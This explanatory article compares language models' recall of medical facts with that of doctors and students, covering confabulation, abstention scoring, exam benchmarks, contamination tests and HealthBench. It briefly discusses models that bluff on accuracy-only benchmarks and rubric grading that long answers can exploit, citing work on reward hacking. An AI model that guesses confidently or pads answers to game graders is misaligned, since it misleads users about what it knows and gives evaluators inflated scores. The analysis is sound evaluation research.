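# Language models' recall of medical and historical facts compared with experts', and how invented details are detected

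## What counts as recall, as an expert and as an invented detail

Large language models, which most people use through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that generate text after training on very large collections of writing. They can answer questions about drug doses or peace treaties without looking anything up, and on some tests they score above trained professionals. They also produce false names, dates and references in the same fluent prose. Any comparison between a model's recall and a doctor's or historian's depends on what the test counts as recall, which people set the standard, and how the scoring treats a wrong answer compared with "I don't know".

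### How a model holds facts

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word in a stretch of text. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that this process encodes broad knowledge, along with the errors and outdated information in the text, up to a fixed cutoff date. Later training, usually with human ratings, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

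Much of the factual knowledge appears to sit in multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of the network that transform its internal representation of each word. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), like earlier work, treats an MLP as a store of key-value pairs. The internal pattern for "capital of France" acts as a key, and the pattern for "Paris" comes out as the value. The paper proves that an MLP with W parameters can store on the order of W / log W facts, so capacity grows almost in proportion to size. However, the model produces text without a record of where each fact came from. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, compare this weakness with failures of source memory in patients.

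A model produces an answer even when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. It computes a probability for each next word and picks among the more likely ones. A question about a birthday makes a date probable, whether or not the training data gave that person's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

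A model outputs "I don't know" only if training has made those words more likely than an answer such as a date. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, found a circuit in Claude that makes the model decline to answer by default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* quotes their explanation that a familiar subject activates features that switch this circuit off. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the detail, it still answers and can invent the detail.

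Language models are especially likely to get rare facts wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in 2024 that a model fresh from pre-training should produce falsehoods at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general argument that generating a valid answer is at least as hard as telling valid answers from invalid ones. No pattern in the data separates a person's true birthday from the 364 false ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that grammar doesn't have this problem because it recurs throughout the text.

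### Recall, recognition, reasoning and search

Closed-book recall means that a model or person answers from memory, with no search and no supplied documents. If a chatbot searches the web or has a treatment guideline pasted into the conversation, its score also reflects the quality of the search or the document, so tests of recall have to exclude these sources. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 short factual questions without giving them any context or tools.

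Recognition means picking the right answer from listed choices, as in a multiple-choice examination. It is easier than producing the answer unaided, partly because some guesses succeed. A candidate who knows half the answers might score 50% on a test with blank answer lines. If the same test lists five options per question, and the candidate guesses blindly on the rest, the score will be about 60%, because a fifth of the guesses will be right. Real candidates do better still, since they can use partial knowledge to rule out some options.

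Reasoning is harder to separate from recall. Diagnosing a patient, or working out which of two chronicles copied the other, requires both knowing facts and reasoning from them, and a wrong conclusion can come from a failure in either. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, reports a study that linked more than 64% of the medical hallucinations it identified to limits in reasoning and the rest to gaps in knowledge or other causes. The reviewers urge caution because the figure comes from a single study and dataset, but it is still a good reason not to treat scores on patient cases as measures of recall.

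Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, complicates all of these comparisons. A recall test is meant to measure which facts a model absorbed in training, so its scores are misleading if the model absorbed the test itself. One check is to keep some questions private and compare scores on the two sets. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the 2025 test, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If the models had memorized the public questions, they would have scored higher on those.

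### Confabulation and hallucination

"Hallucination" is the usual word for false model output. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as cases in which a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true." In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to the word because language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for incorrect details that the speaker does not recognize as incorrect.

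*Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the clinical word "confabulation" to Korsakoff's accounts of amnesic patients. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous, dreamlike confabulation from a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which a patient appears to cover a gap in memory. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man who entered a London hospital in the early 2000s. He said that the year was 1976, Margaret Thatcher was prime minister and Richard Nixon was president. Both had held those offices, but not in 1976 and never at the same time. Such patients usually believe what they say, hence the phrase "honest lying".

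Philosophers have criticized both "hallucination" and "confabulation" as terms for chatbot errors. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue that hallucination belongs to perception, while a chatbot produces language. They add that specialists disagree about what confabulation means, and that the sense concerning memory involves seeming to remember an event from one's own past, which a chatbot does not have. They also reject "bullshit", which Hicks, Humphries and Slater defend in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, arguing that ChatGPT is designed to produce convincing text, whether or not the text is true.

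Some doctors object to the term "hallucination". Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) propose "AI misinformation" instead, because "hallucination" can stigmatize people who experience hallucinations. Emsley (2023), a journal editor who could not trace several references that ChatGPT had supplied, prefers "fabrications and falsifications" but accepts "confabulations" if one assumes no malice.

These objections are strongest against using either word to explain what happens inside a model. De Boer and colleagues use "confabulation" but say the likeness is in observable behavior, with fundamentally different mechanisms underneath. The word works well enough as a label for a kind of output that people can check and count. Here, a confabulation is a specific, fluent statement, such as a name, date, dose or reference, that is false or refers to nothing and sounds remembered.

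An invented detail often appears in an otherwise true answer. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may reply "KRAS G12D". The protein is correct, but the drug targets the G12C form. The final letter names the amino acid that replaces glycine at position 12, and sotorasib binds to the cysteine found there only in G12C. Similarly, a model might state that the powers at the Congress of Vienna signed its Final Act on 19 June 1815. Only the day is wrong. They signed it on 9 June, so the error moves the signing from nine days before the Battle of Waterloo to the day after.

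The sotorasib answer also shows how much technical definitions of "confabulation" differ. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and includes this answer as an example because the model sometimes gives G12C and sometimes G12D in response to identical instructions. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use it only for errors that persist through every rephrasing, change of instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". By their test, the sotorasib error would not be a confabulation. Rates of "confabulation" from the two lines of work are therefore not comparable.

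Guesses are sometimes right, and in a test a lucky guess counts as recall. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that falsity should not be part of the definition of confabulation in people, because the same process can produce true or false statements.

### The human baselines

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same questions as the model, under stated conditions. Studies can choose very different groups, so the meaning of "exceeds experts" depends on which group was tested.

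The pass mark is the easiest comparison to report because it requires no human participants. Examiners set it as a minimum standard, and most successful candidates score some way above it. A model that scores 65% against a pass mark of 60% passes, but may still rank below most human candidates.

Beating the average candidate is a stronger result, though the average includes people who failed. Candidates have usually revised the whole syllabus for months, so the exam tests them near the peak of their recall. If researchers test the same students again some months later, they measure what the students still remember, and the average score falls as people forget. A fixed model could therefore score below the students' average in June and above it in December with the same score both times.

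Most readers take "experts" to mean practising specialists, whose scores depend heavily on how well the questions match their specialty. A cardiologist may have forgotten much of the dermatology learned as a student, and a historian of Tudor England may know little about the Han dynasty. A model that outscores them on a broad test has shown breadth, but showing that it recalls more than they do about their own subject requires questions from that subject.

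A closed-book model that matches a specialist with references has recalled as much as a trained reader can remember or look up in the time allowed. A model that scores lower may still recall more than the specialist could unaided. References also help some people more than others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, Artificial Analysis lists 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts who had web access. Random guessing would give 25%. These questions test reasoning as well as recall, but the gap shows why any comparison needs to record expertise and search access separately.

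### Scoring right, wrong and declined answers

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Researchers treat it inconsistently. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define the term as a confident or plausible error. Yet 23 of the 24 first authors they surveyed thought that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty.

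Jackson and colleagues use another AI model to sort answers into four classes. For a question whose reference answer is 24.8, "24.8" is right, "25" is partially right, "28.0" is wrong, and a statement of uncertainty with no figure counts as declined. Different scores calculated from these counts can rank the same models differently. For example, in a hypothetical test of 100 questions with no partially right answers, Model A gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and declines 10. Model B gets 58 right and 5 wrong, and declines 37.

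| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right / all questions | 68% | 58% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong / (wrong + partial + declined) | 22/32 = 69% | 5/42 = 12% |
| Net score | percent right − percent wrong | 46 | 53 |
| Error share among attempted answers | wrong / (right + partial + wrong) | 22/90 = 24% | 5/63 = 8% |

Model A leads on accuracy but trails on every other measure. Its hallucination rate of 69% means that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 69% of the time, not that 69% of all its answers were false. A model with 95 right answers, 4 wrong and 1 declined would have a hallucination rate of 80%, even though only 4 of its 100 responses would be false. For someone reading an answer, the share of attempted answers that are wrong is closer to the practical risk.

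A model that declines every question gets a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original AA-Omniscience results.

Which model is preferable depends on how harmful an error is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, Model A scores 68 − 22k and Model B scores 58 − 5k. Model B scores higher when k exceeds 10/17, or about 0.59. In a pub quiz k is zero, so Model A scores higher. For drug doses a user might set k at 5, which gives Model A −42 and Model B 33.

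A guess with probability p of being right adds p − k(1 − p) to the score on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Under the net score, where k is 1, p must be greater than 1/2. Under plain accuracy, where k is 0, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score, which is why Kalai and colleagues blame common benchmarks for rewarding bluffs.

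To decline at the right moments, a model needs good calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a weather forecast. When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time. Calibration differs from knowledge, and accuracy alone doesn't separate them. If Model B had guessed on its 37 declined questions and got 11 right, its accuracy would have risen to 69%, just above Model A's, and its net score would have fallen from 53 to 38, with no change in the facts it held.

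## Medical examinations: models against doctors and students

Medical examinations let researchers compare models with doctors using existing questions, agreed answers and a set pass mark. On multiple-choice questions, the best models now score above most of the human figures that researchers cite, but their scores fall steeply without the answer choices. The human figures are also based on weaker evidence than the word "expert" suggests.

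### Scores on four sets of questions

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions from four public sets. The main comparison covers twelve of the models, a smaller and a larger one from each of OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Mistral and Google. The other two are from OpenAI and Qwen.

The questions in MedQA-USMLE come from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which most doctors must pass to practise in the US. A typical question describes a patient in about 117 words and asks for the diagnosis or the next step in treatment. MedMCQA questions come from the entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India and average only 13 words. Each PubMedQA question includes the abstract of a published study without its conclusion and asks whether the answer to the study's question is yes, no or maybe. MedBullets consists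 of patient cases for people preparing for the USMLE.

| Question set | Questions | Best model | "Expert" figure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 1,273 | 94.7% | 87% | 60% |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 83.8% | 90% | 50% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 81.6% | 78% | none |
| MedBullets | 303 | 89.1% | none | none |

Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for the best score on MedQA-USMLE and MedMCQA. Qwen led on PubMedQA and Luna on MedBullets.

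On MedQA-USMLE, the two leading models beat the expert figure by 7.7 points, far more than sampling error could explain. The lead on PubMedQA is marginal, because the 95% confidence interval for the top score (78.0% to 84.8%) begins at the expert figure. On MedMCQA, the best models fall 6.2 points short of the experts. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe a MedMCQA question as asking for a single fact from one of 21 subjects, so this set comes closest to testing memory alone and its result matters most for recall.

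MedMCQA tests more than recall, though. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), who introduced the set in *MedMCQA*, described most of its questions as non-factoid. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, lists fact retrieval, diagnosis, comparison and mathematical reasoning among the skills MedMCQA requires. Still, MedMCQA's answers are short and often very specific. In a sample that Pal and colleagues sorted by type, 22% were drug names and 11% were doses.

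Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) write in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* that the USMLE questions lean more towards problem-solving. A medical expert on their team read 50 explanations that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, produced while answering USMLE questions. Of the 34 explanations that led to a wrong answer, 86% contained a faulty reasoning step and 74% showed incorrect or insufficient knowledge. Many had both problems, so a wrong answer on MedQA-USMLE doesn't show by itself that the model lacked a fact.

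Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test any Claude or Gemini model, or any of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. The only Google models they tested were two versions of MedGemma, a small medical model. Newer models do better on MedQA. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, ran the same 1,273 MedQA questions in October 2026 without search or tools, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 96.9%. They did not use MedMCQA, so a leading model may already have passed 90% on that set.

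Freyer and colleagues also ran three models at a lower and a higher setting for reasoning effort. The higher setting changed each model's accuracy by less than 1.5 points, and lowered it for one of them. None of the differences was statistically significant. Extra reasoning adds little on these questions, perhaps because the models already know the relevant facts or because scores this high leave little room to improve.

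Faulty answer keys explain part of the shortfall on MedMCQA. All twelve main models missed the same 48 of its 1,000 questions, but only 12 of the 1,273 in MedQA-USMLE. Across the four sets, all twelve missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. Some MedMCQA questions have garbled choices, and one refers to a figure that the dataset does not contain. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys. After a second review, 65 of the 107 still looked wrong, outdated or open to another answer. No doctor checked these judgments, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Even without the 48 MedMCQA questions that every model missed, the best score rises only to 88.0%.

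### Who the experts were

Nananukul and Kejriwal took the figures of 87%, 90% and 78% from a table by Liévin and colleagues, who label all three "expert score" even though the figures are for very different people doing different tasks.

The 87% expert score for MedQA-USMLE probably comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. That paper puts the 95th percentile of real USMLE candidates at around 87%, and Liévin and colleagues give 87% for both MedQA-USMLE and the USMLE questions in MMLU. The link is an inference from these matching figures. If it is right, the "expert" is an exam candidate who outscored 95% of the others, and nobody answered the MedQA questions to produce the number. *AgentClinic* (2024), a test of AI in simulated clinics, repeats the figure without that detail, calling it the "human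 expert score" and citing Liévin and colleagues.

A model that scores 94.7% has beaten a very strong exam candidate at the 95th percentile, provided that the MedQA questions are about as hard as the real USMLE. Most readers would expect a comparison with practising doctors, but USMLE candidates are mostly medical students and recent graduates who have just revised. Practising doctors would probably score lower on such a broad exam, though how far the model has beaten them is unknown.

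For MedMCQA, Pal and colleagues write that "merit candidates" in the Indian exams average 90% of the marks, but they do not cite a source or define the term. The candidates already hold a medical degree and are competing for specialist training places, so a merit candidate is presumably one of the top scorers. Selecting people by their exam scores also inflates their average, because some of them were lucky and would score lower on another exam. The 90% refers to marks in whole exams, while the models answered a sample of questions from many years. The 6.2-point human lead on MedMCQA therefore depends on a number whose origin readers cannot check.

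The 78% expert score on PubMedQA comes from one medical student. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, had two medical students label the questions. One read the whole abstract, including the conclusion, which usually gives the answer away. The other read the abstract without the conclusion, as the models do. When they disagreed, they discussed the question until they settled on a label or dropped it. The expert score is the share of the second student's original answers that matched the final labels. Because the abstract is provided, PubMedQA tests reading comprehension rather than closed-book recall.

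None of the three figures comes from practising doctors answering these questions from memory.

### What happens without the answer choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal then removed the answer choices from the 2,576 questions in MedQA-USMLE, MedMCQA and MedBullets. The twelve main models wrote their own answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each one matched the answer key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, with every model losing between 24 and 40 points.

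| Question set | Mean of 12 models, with choices | Mean of 12 models, without | GPT-5.6 Luna, with choices | GPT-5.6 Luna, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 88.0% | 59.3% | 94.7% | 76.5% |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 83.8% | 52.1% |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 89.1% | 67.3% |

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of the multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the choices, by ruling out implausible ones or recognizing the right one. But models can also recall medical facts, since GPT-5.6 Luna produced the expected answer to three-quarters of the MedQA questions without any choices. The size of the drop in score when the choices are removed is harder to interpret.

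Blind guessing explains only a small part of the drop. With four options per question, a model that scores 82.3% and guesses whenever it can't recall the answer must be recalling about 76% of the answers. Removing lucky guesses would therefore lower its score by about 6 points, leaving another 25 to explain. Partial knowledge must account for some of these, since a model that can rule out two options may still be unable to produce the answer when no options are given.

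People also do better when they can see the options, but no human took the open version, so there is no way to tell whether a fall of 31 points is large. The merit candidates who average 90% with choices might score 60% or 80% without them. Models' open answers therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with people's multiple-choice scores.

Some questions also make no sense without their answer choices. One MedMCQA question asks for the true statement about a child's lower second baby molar. Many statements about that tooth are true, but the answer key lists only one. Short questions also give the model less information for narrowing down the answer, which may be why the mean score fell more on MedMCQA (about 36 points) than on MedQA-USMLE (about 29) or MedBullets (about 28).

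The judge compared each free answer with a single key (3.4 words on average). It appears to have done this accurately. An independent reviewer, a licensed veterinarian, agreed with 49 of 50 sampled verdicts and called the other borderline, where the judge had accepted "DNA damage" but the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. This check shows only that the judge applied the key faithfully, and a medically sound answer that differs from the key still counts as wrong.

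Some evidence hints that this happened fairly often. About a quarter of the answers that the judge accepted repeated the correct choice word for word, while only about 3% of those it rejected repeated a wrong choice. If the models had usually confused the right answer with another listed choice, we would expect more exact matches among the rejected answers. Many of the rejected answers seem not to have been on the original list. Some were surely mistakes, but others may have been correct at a different level of detail.

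At least one model also appears to have reasoned much less in the open version. Qwen 3.5 9B ran in its reasoning mode on the multiple-choice questions and used about 5,700 tokens (pieces of words) per question, counting both the prompt and the output. Without the choices, it used about 530. The missing choices are too short to explain a tenfold difference, so some of the 37 points the model lost may come from the change in reasoning.

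The open score is best read as a rough lower bound on what the models can recall, and the multiple-choice score as an upper bound. The bounds are far apart, at 52% and 84% for GPT-5.6 Luna on MedMCQA. To narrow the gap, researchers would have to give doctors the same open questions and accept every answer that a panel of specialists considers correct.

### Have the models seen the questions before?

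All four sets are public and have been copied to many places online, so a model may have been trained on the questions. Outsiders have to look for indirect signs of this because developers rarely disclose their training data. MedMCQA has an official test set with unpublished answers, which researchers can use only by submitting their results to a leaderboard. Nananukul and Kejriwal instead used the validation questions, whose answers are public.

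In a test for contamination, each model received only the four answer choices and had to write the question. The judge decided whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%. The models that answered best also reconstructed the most questions.

A quarter is weaker evidence of memorization than it sounds, because the answer choices can reveal a lot about the question. One USMLE question that Liévin and colleagues reproduce offers roseola, erythema infectiosum, rubella and Kawasaki disease. A doctor who had never seen the question would guess from those choices alone that it concerned a young child with a fever and a rash. The patient is in fact an 11-month-old whose rash appears after a fever of 39°C has gone.

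Nananukul and Kejriwal checked this explanation by having Claude Opus 5.5 rate 120 of the successful reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, Claude judged that a model could infer 107 of them from the choices and standard textbook knowledge. It found no reconstruction in either run that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, such as an unusual age or test result. This check is weaker evidence than it appears, because the instructions had told the models to write a minimal question and not to invent details about the patient.

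A more direct test gave each model the first half of each of 180 longer questions. One version of the prompt named the dataset and told the model to finish the question exactly as it appears there. The other version called it only a medical exam question. A model that had memorized the dataset should do better when told its name. On a standard measure of overlap with the true text, the models averaged 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Out of 2,160 attempts in each version, 10 completions were nearly word-for-word with the name and 4 without it.

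The models scored higher on the questions they could rebuild from the answer choices. With the choices visible, they averaged 88.4% on these questions and 81.0% on the rest. Without the choices, they averaged 62.9% and 48.4%. Familiarity with the questions may have helped, or some questions may cover well-known material, which makes them easier both to answer and to rebuild. The second explanation fits better, because the link between rebuilding a question and answering it correctly disappeared when different models were compared on the same question.

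Familiarity of this kind also adds little to the overall scores. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 89.6% on all the questions in this test and 88.0% on those it could not rebuild, so memory of the questions added at most 1.6 points.

These tests are evidence against wholesale memorization of the wording, but they cannot rule out contamination. A model may be unable to reproduce a question it has seen many times. It could also have learned from an online copy which answer goes with a description, without retaining the exact words. Freyer and colleagues did not measure prior exposure either, and they recommend that future studies use new questions. Questions that examiners write after a model's training has ended would give much clearer evidence.

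### People and models on the same questions

A fairer comparison gives people and models the same questions. Leufkens, Pons-Kühnemann and colleagues did this at the University of Giessen in Germany for *Comparative analysis between the performance of ChatGPT and medical students*. In April 2025, 143 medical students answered ten five-option questions from the state exam that most of them had taken about 26 weeks earlier. The researchers deliberately tested them after the effects of revision had faded. The students' median score was 7 out of 10, while ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4 mini each scored 9.

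Leufkens and colleagues attribute the students' lower score partly to forgetting, but their study provides no direct evidence for this. They cite earlier research in which students' accuracy in physiology fell from 70.4% to 53.5% over about 16 weeks. In their own study, the Giessen students averaged 67.7%, slightly above the 66.8% that candidates in the original exam had averaged on the same ten questions. This comparison could hide some forgetting, because the two groups are different people and the Giessen students may have looked up the answers after their exam.

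The models' scores are also very imprecise because there were only ten questions. A score of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to almost 100%. The researchers chose clinically relevant, moderately difficult questions and left out chemistry and mathematics. They describe the work as an exploratory pilot.

All three models missed the same question, which asked why high blood pressure can increase urine output. The correct answer is that more blood flows through the inner part of the kidney. The models chose increased filtration in the outer part, which was also the most common wrong answer among the students. 64 students chose it, while 50 answered correctly.

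Comparisons with specialists have used very small groups. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, four gastroenterologists averaged 50.9%, with individual scores from 37.9% to 69.0%. The more experienced doctors averaged 62.8% and the trainees 38.9%. All five models did better than both groups, and the best, ChatGPT-o1, scored 84.0%, 15 points above the highest-scoring doctor.

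These questions came from the doctors' own specialty, so forgetting other fields does not explain their errors. The result also suggests that working doctors differ considerably from the top exam candidates behind the 87% and 90% figures, although the exams differ too much for a direct comparison. With four people, the 95% confidence interval for the human average runs from 27% to 74%. The researchers call the human results preliminary, and four people are too few to represent gastroenterologists in general.

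An earlier study, *Evaluating large language models on a highly-specialized topic, radiation oncology physics*, found a narrower lead. It compared medical physicists with the models of 2023 on the physics of radiation treatment. Every model beat a group of non-experts, but only GPT-4 beat the physicists overall. The physicists did better than GPT-4 on the questions that required mathematics, so GPT-4's advantage must have come from the other questions, as one would expect if its strength lay in recall. Models have since become far better at mathematics.

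### Subjects, languages and model size

If some medical subjects depend more on memory than others, scores by subject should help isolate recall. The available breakdown for MedMCQA is old. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) reports that Codex, an OpenAI model, scored 65.2% in pathology, 64.8% in biochemistry and 64.4% in pharmacology, but 47.5% in anatomy and 33.3% in psychiatry.

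Memorization alone does not explain this pattern. Pharmacology and anatomy both require students to learn many names, yet Codex scored 17 points higher in pharmacology. This may be because textbooks and research papers often mention drugs and their effects, while much of anatomy concerns spatial relations that students learn from pictures. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not break their scores down by subject, so it is unclear whether current models are still weak in anatomy.

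*JMed48k* (2026) tests models on Japan's licensing exams for 11 health professions, with 9,905 questions that need no images. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 95.5% across the professions and GPT-5 averaged 95.1%, about as high as the best MedQA scores in English. The strongest models can recall medical knowledge in Japanese too, at least when they are given answer choices.

Their scores were less even across the professions. For high-performing models, the gap between the highest and lowest profession scores ranged from 13 to 26 points. Models consistently scored highest on the exams for physicians and nurses. They scored lowest on those for dentists, public health nurses and orthoptists, who treat disorders of eye movement. This fits the rule that models are weakest on facts that few documents mention, since far more people write about general medicine than about orthoptics. The exams may also differ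 in difficulty, and separating the two explanations would require scores from human candidates.

A model's size seems to matter most when it has to supply the facts itself. In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, each developer's larger model beat its smaller one by an average of 10.8 points on MedMCQA and 8.8 on MedQA-USMLE. On PubMedQA, where the abstract contains the relevant findings, the lead was only 1.3 points. Larger models can store more facts, so one would expect this pattern if the exams largely tested recall. Removing the answer choices widened the average lead on the three exam sets from 10.1 to 13.4 points, but this increase is less certain because it disappears when one compares odds instead of percentages.

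Extra medical training has not made up for smaller size. The best medical model in *JMed48k*, Lingshu 32B, scored 65.0%, below even the smallest general open model. Google's MedGemma 27B did much better on the English exam questions, scoring 86.1% with answer choices, slightly ahead of the far larger general-purpose Mistral Large 3 at 84.9%. Without the choices, MedGemma fell to 48.5% and Mistral to 57.1%.

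## Doctors and models answering clinical questions in their own words

Because patients' questions don't come with answer choices, several studies have compared free-text answers, either from doctors and models or from competing AI tools. These tests are closer to medical work than exams are, but their scores reflect clarity, completeness and judgment as well as factual accuracy. In many of the studies, the doctors or the tools could also look things up.

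### How rubric grading works

Two good answers to a question about chest pain may not share a single sentence, so a grader can't just compare them with an answer key. In rubric grading, doctors write a checklist for each question of what a good answer should contain and avoid, and assign points to each item. A doctor or a separate model then marks which items the answer meets.

OpenAI used this method in HealthBench, which it released in May 2025. According to TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 realistic conversations, with 48,562 checklist items in all. Each item is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty. The items range from stating required facts to avoiding technical jargon, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The model under test answers the user's last message, and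 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks the answer.

The score is the total points for every item met, including negative points, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose someone taking the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A rubric might give 10 points for warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, 5 for suggesting paracetamol, 5 for advising a call to a pharmacist and 4 for listing signs of bleeding. It might deduct 10 for calling the combination safe. A doctor whose two-sentence answer gives the warning and suggests paracetamol gets 15 of 24 points, or 63%. A model that covers all four positive items gets 100%, even if it also states the wrong maximum dose of paracetamol, because no item mentions the dose.

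Rubrics of this kind favour long answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 76.1% of HealthBench items as rewarding an answer for including something and 22.5% as rewarding it for leaving something out, so each extra sentence is a chance to earn points. Doctors tend to write briefly. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500.

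Other tests penalize errors more severely. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives an answer zero if it contains any safety-critical error. HealthBench only subtracts points for such an error, and only if the rubric lists it.

### Doctors' scores on HealthBench

OpenAI also collected answers from doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 both outscored the doctors. In earlier tests, from September 2024, doctors could still improve older models' answers by editing them. OpenAI reports that scores rose quickly between model generations, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3.

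HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026. It contains 525 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot about patient care, documentation and medical research. Its human baseline is much stronger than those from the exams. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that doctors answered tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. The scores below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

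| Who answered | Score out of 100 | Points above or below doctors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Doctors | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians, which had the top score, can search millions of peer-reviewed sources, so its score doesn't measure recall. The base GPT-5.4 scored only 4.4 points higher than the doctors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them. Answer length matters less here than in the first HealthBench because the official score adjusts for it.

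The choice of questions probably put the models at a disadvantage. About a third of the conversations came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest ones by a factor of 3.5. The models might have had a larger lead on ordinary questions.

For a later comparison, OpenAI replaced the automatic grader with a panel of doctors. Other doctors again wrote answers with unlimited time and the internet, but without AI, and the panel judged these alongside the models' answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the doctors on every criterion, including accuracy. As examples of the doctors' failures, OpenAI lists missing a warning sign, not asking for necessary context and not adapting advice to local healthcare, all of which can happen even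 when a doctor knows all the relevant facts.

### How much of the score is about facts

HealthBench sorts its items into five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication and instruction following. Overall scores can rise substantially with little change in accuracy. *Health-SCORE* (2026) tested a method that guides answers with a short set of general grading criteria. On one group of HealthBench tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 0.23 to 0.50 for context awareness and from 0.54 to 0.65 for communication, but only from 0.64 to 0.69 for accuracy.

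Newer models show a similar imbalance. *InclusionMed* (2026) ran HealthBench Professional on 22 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The ten models that ranked highest across its five tests all scored better on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions. Treatment planning was also weaker than assessment and diagnosis. *InclusionMed* left the original HealthBench out of its ranking because it no longer distinguished well between the models.

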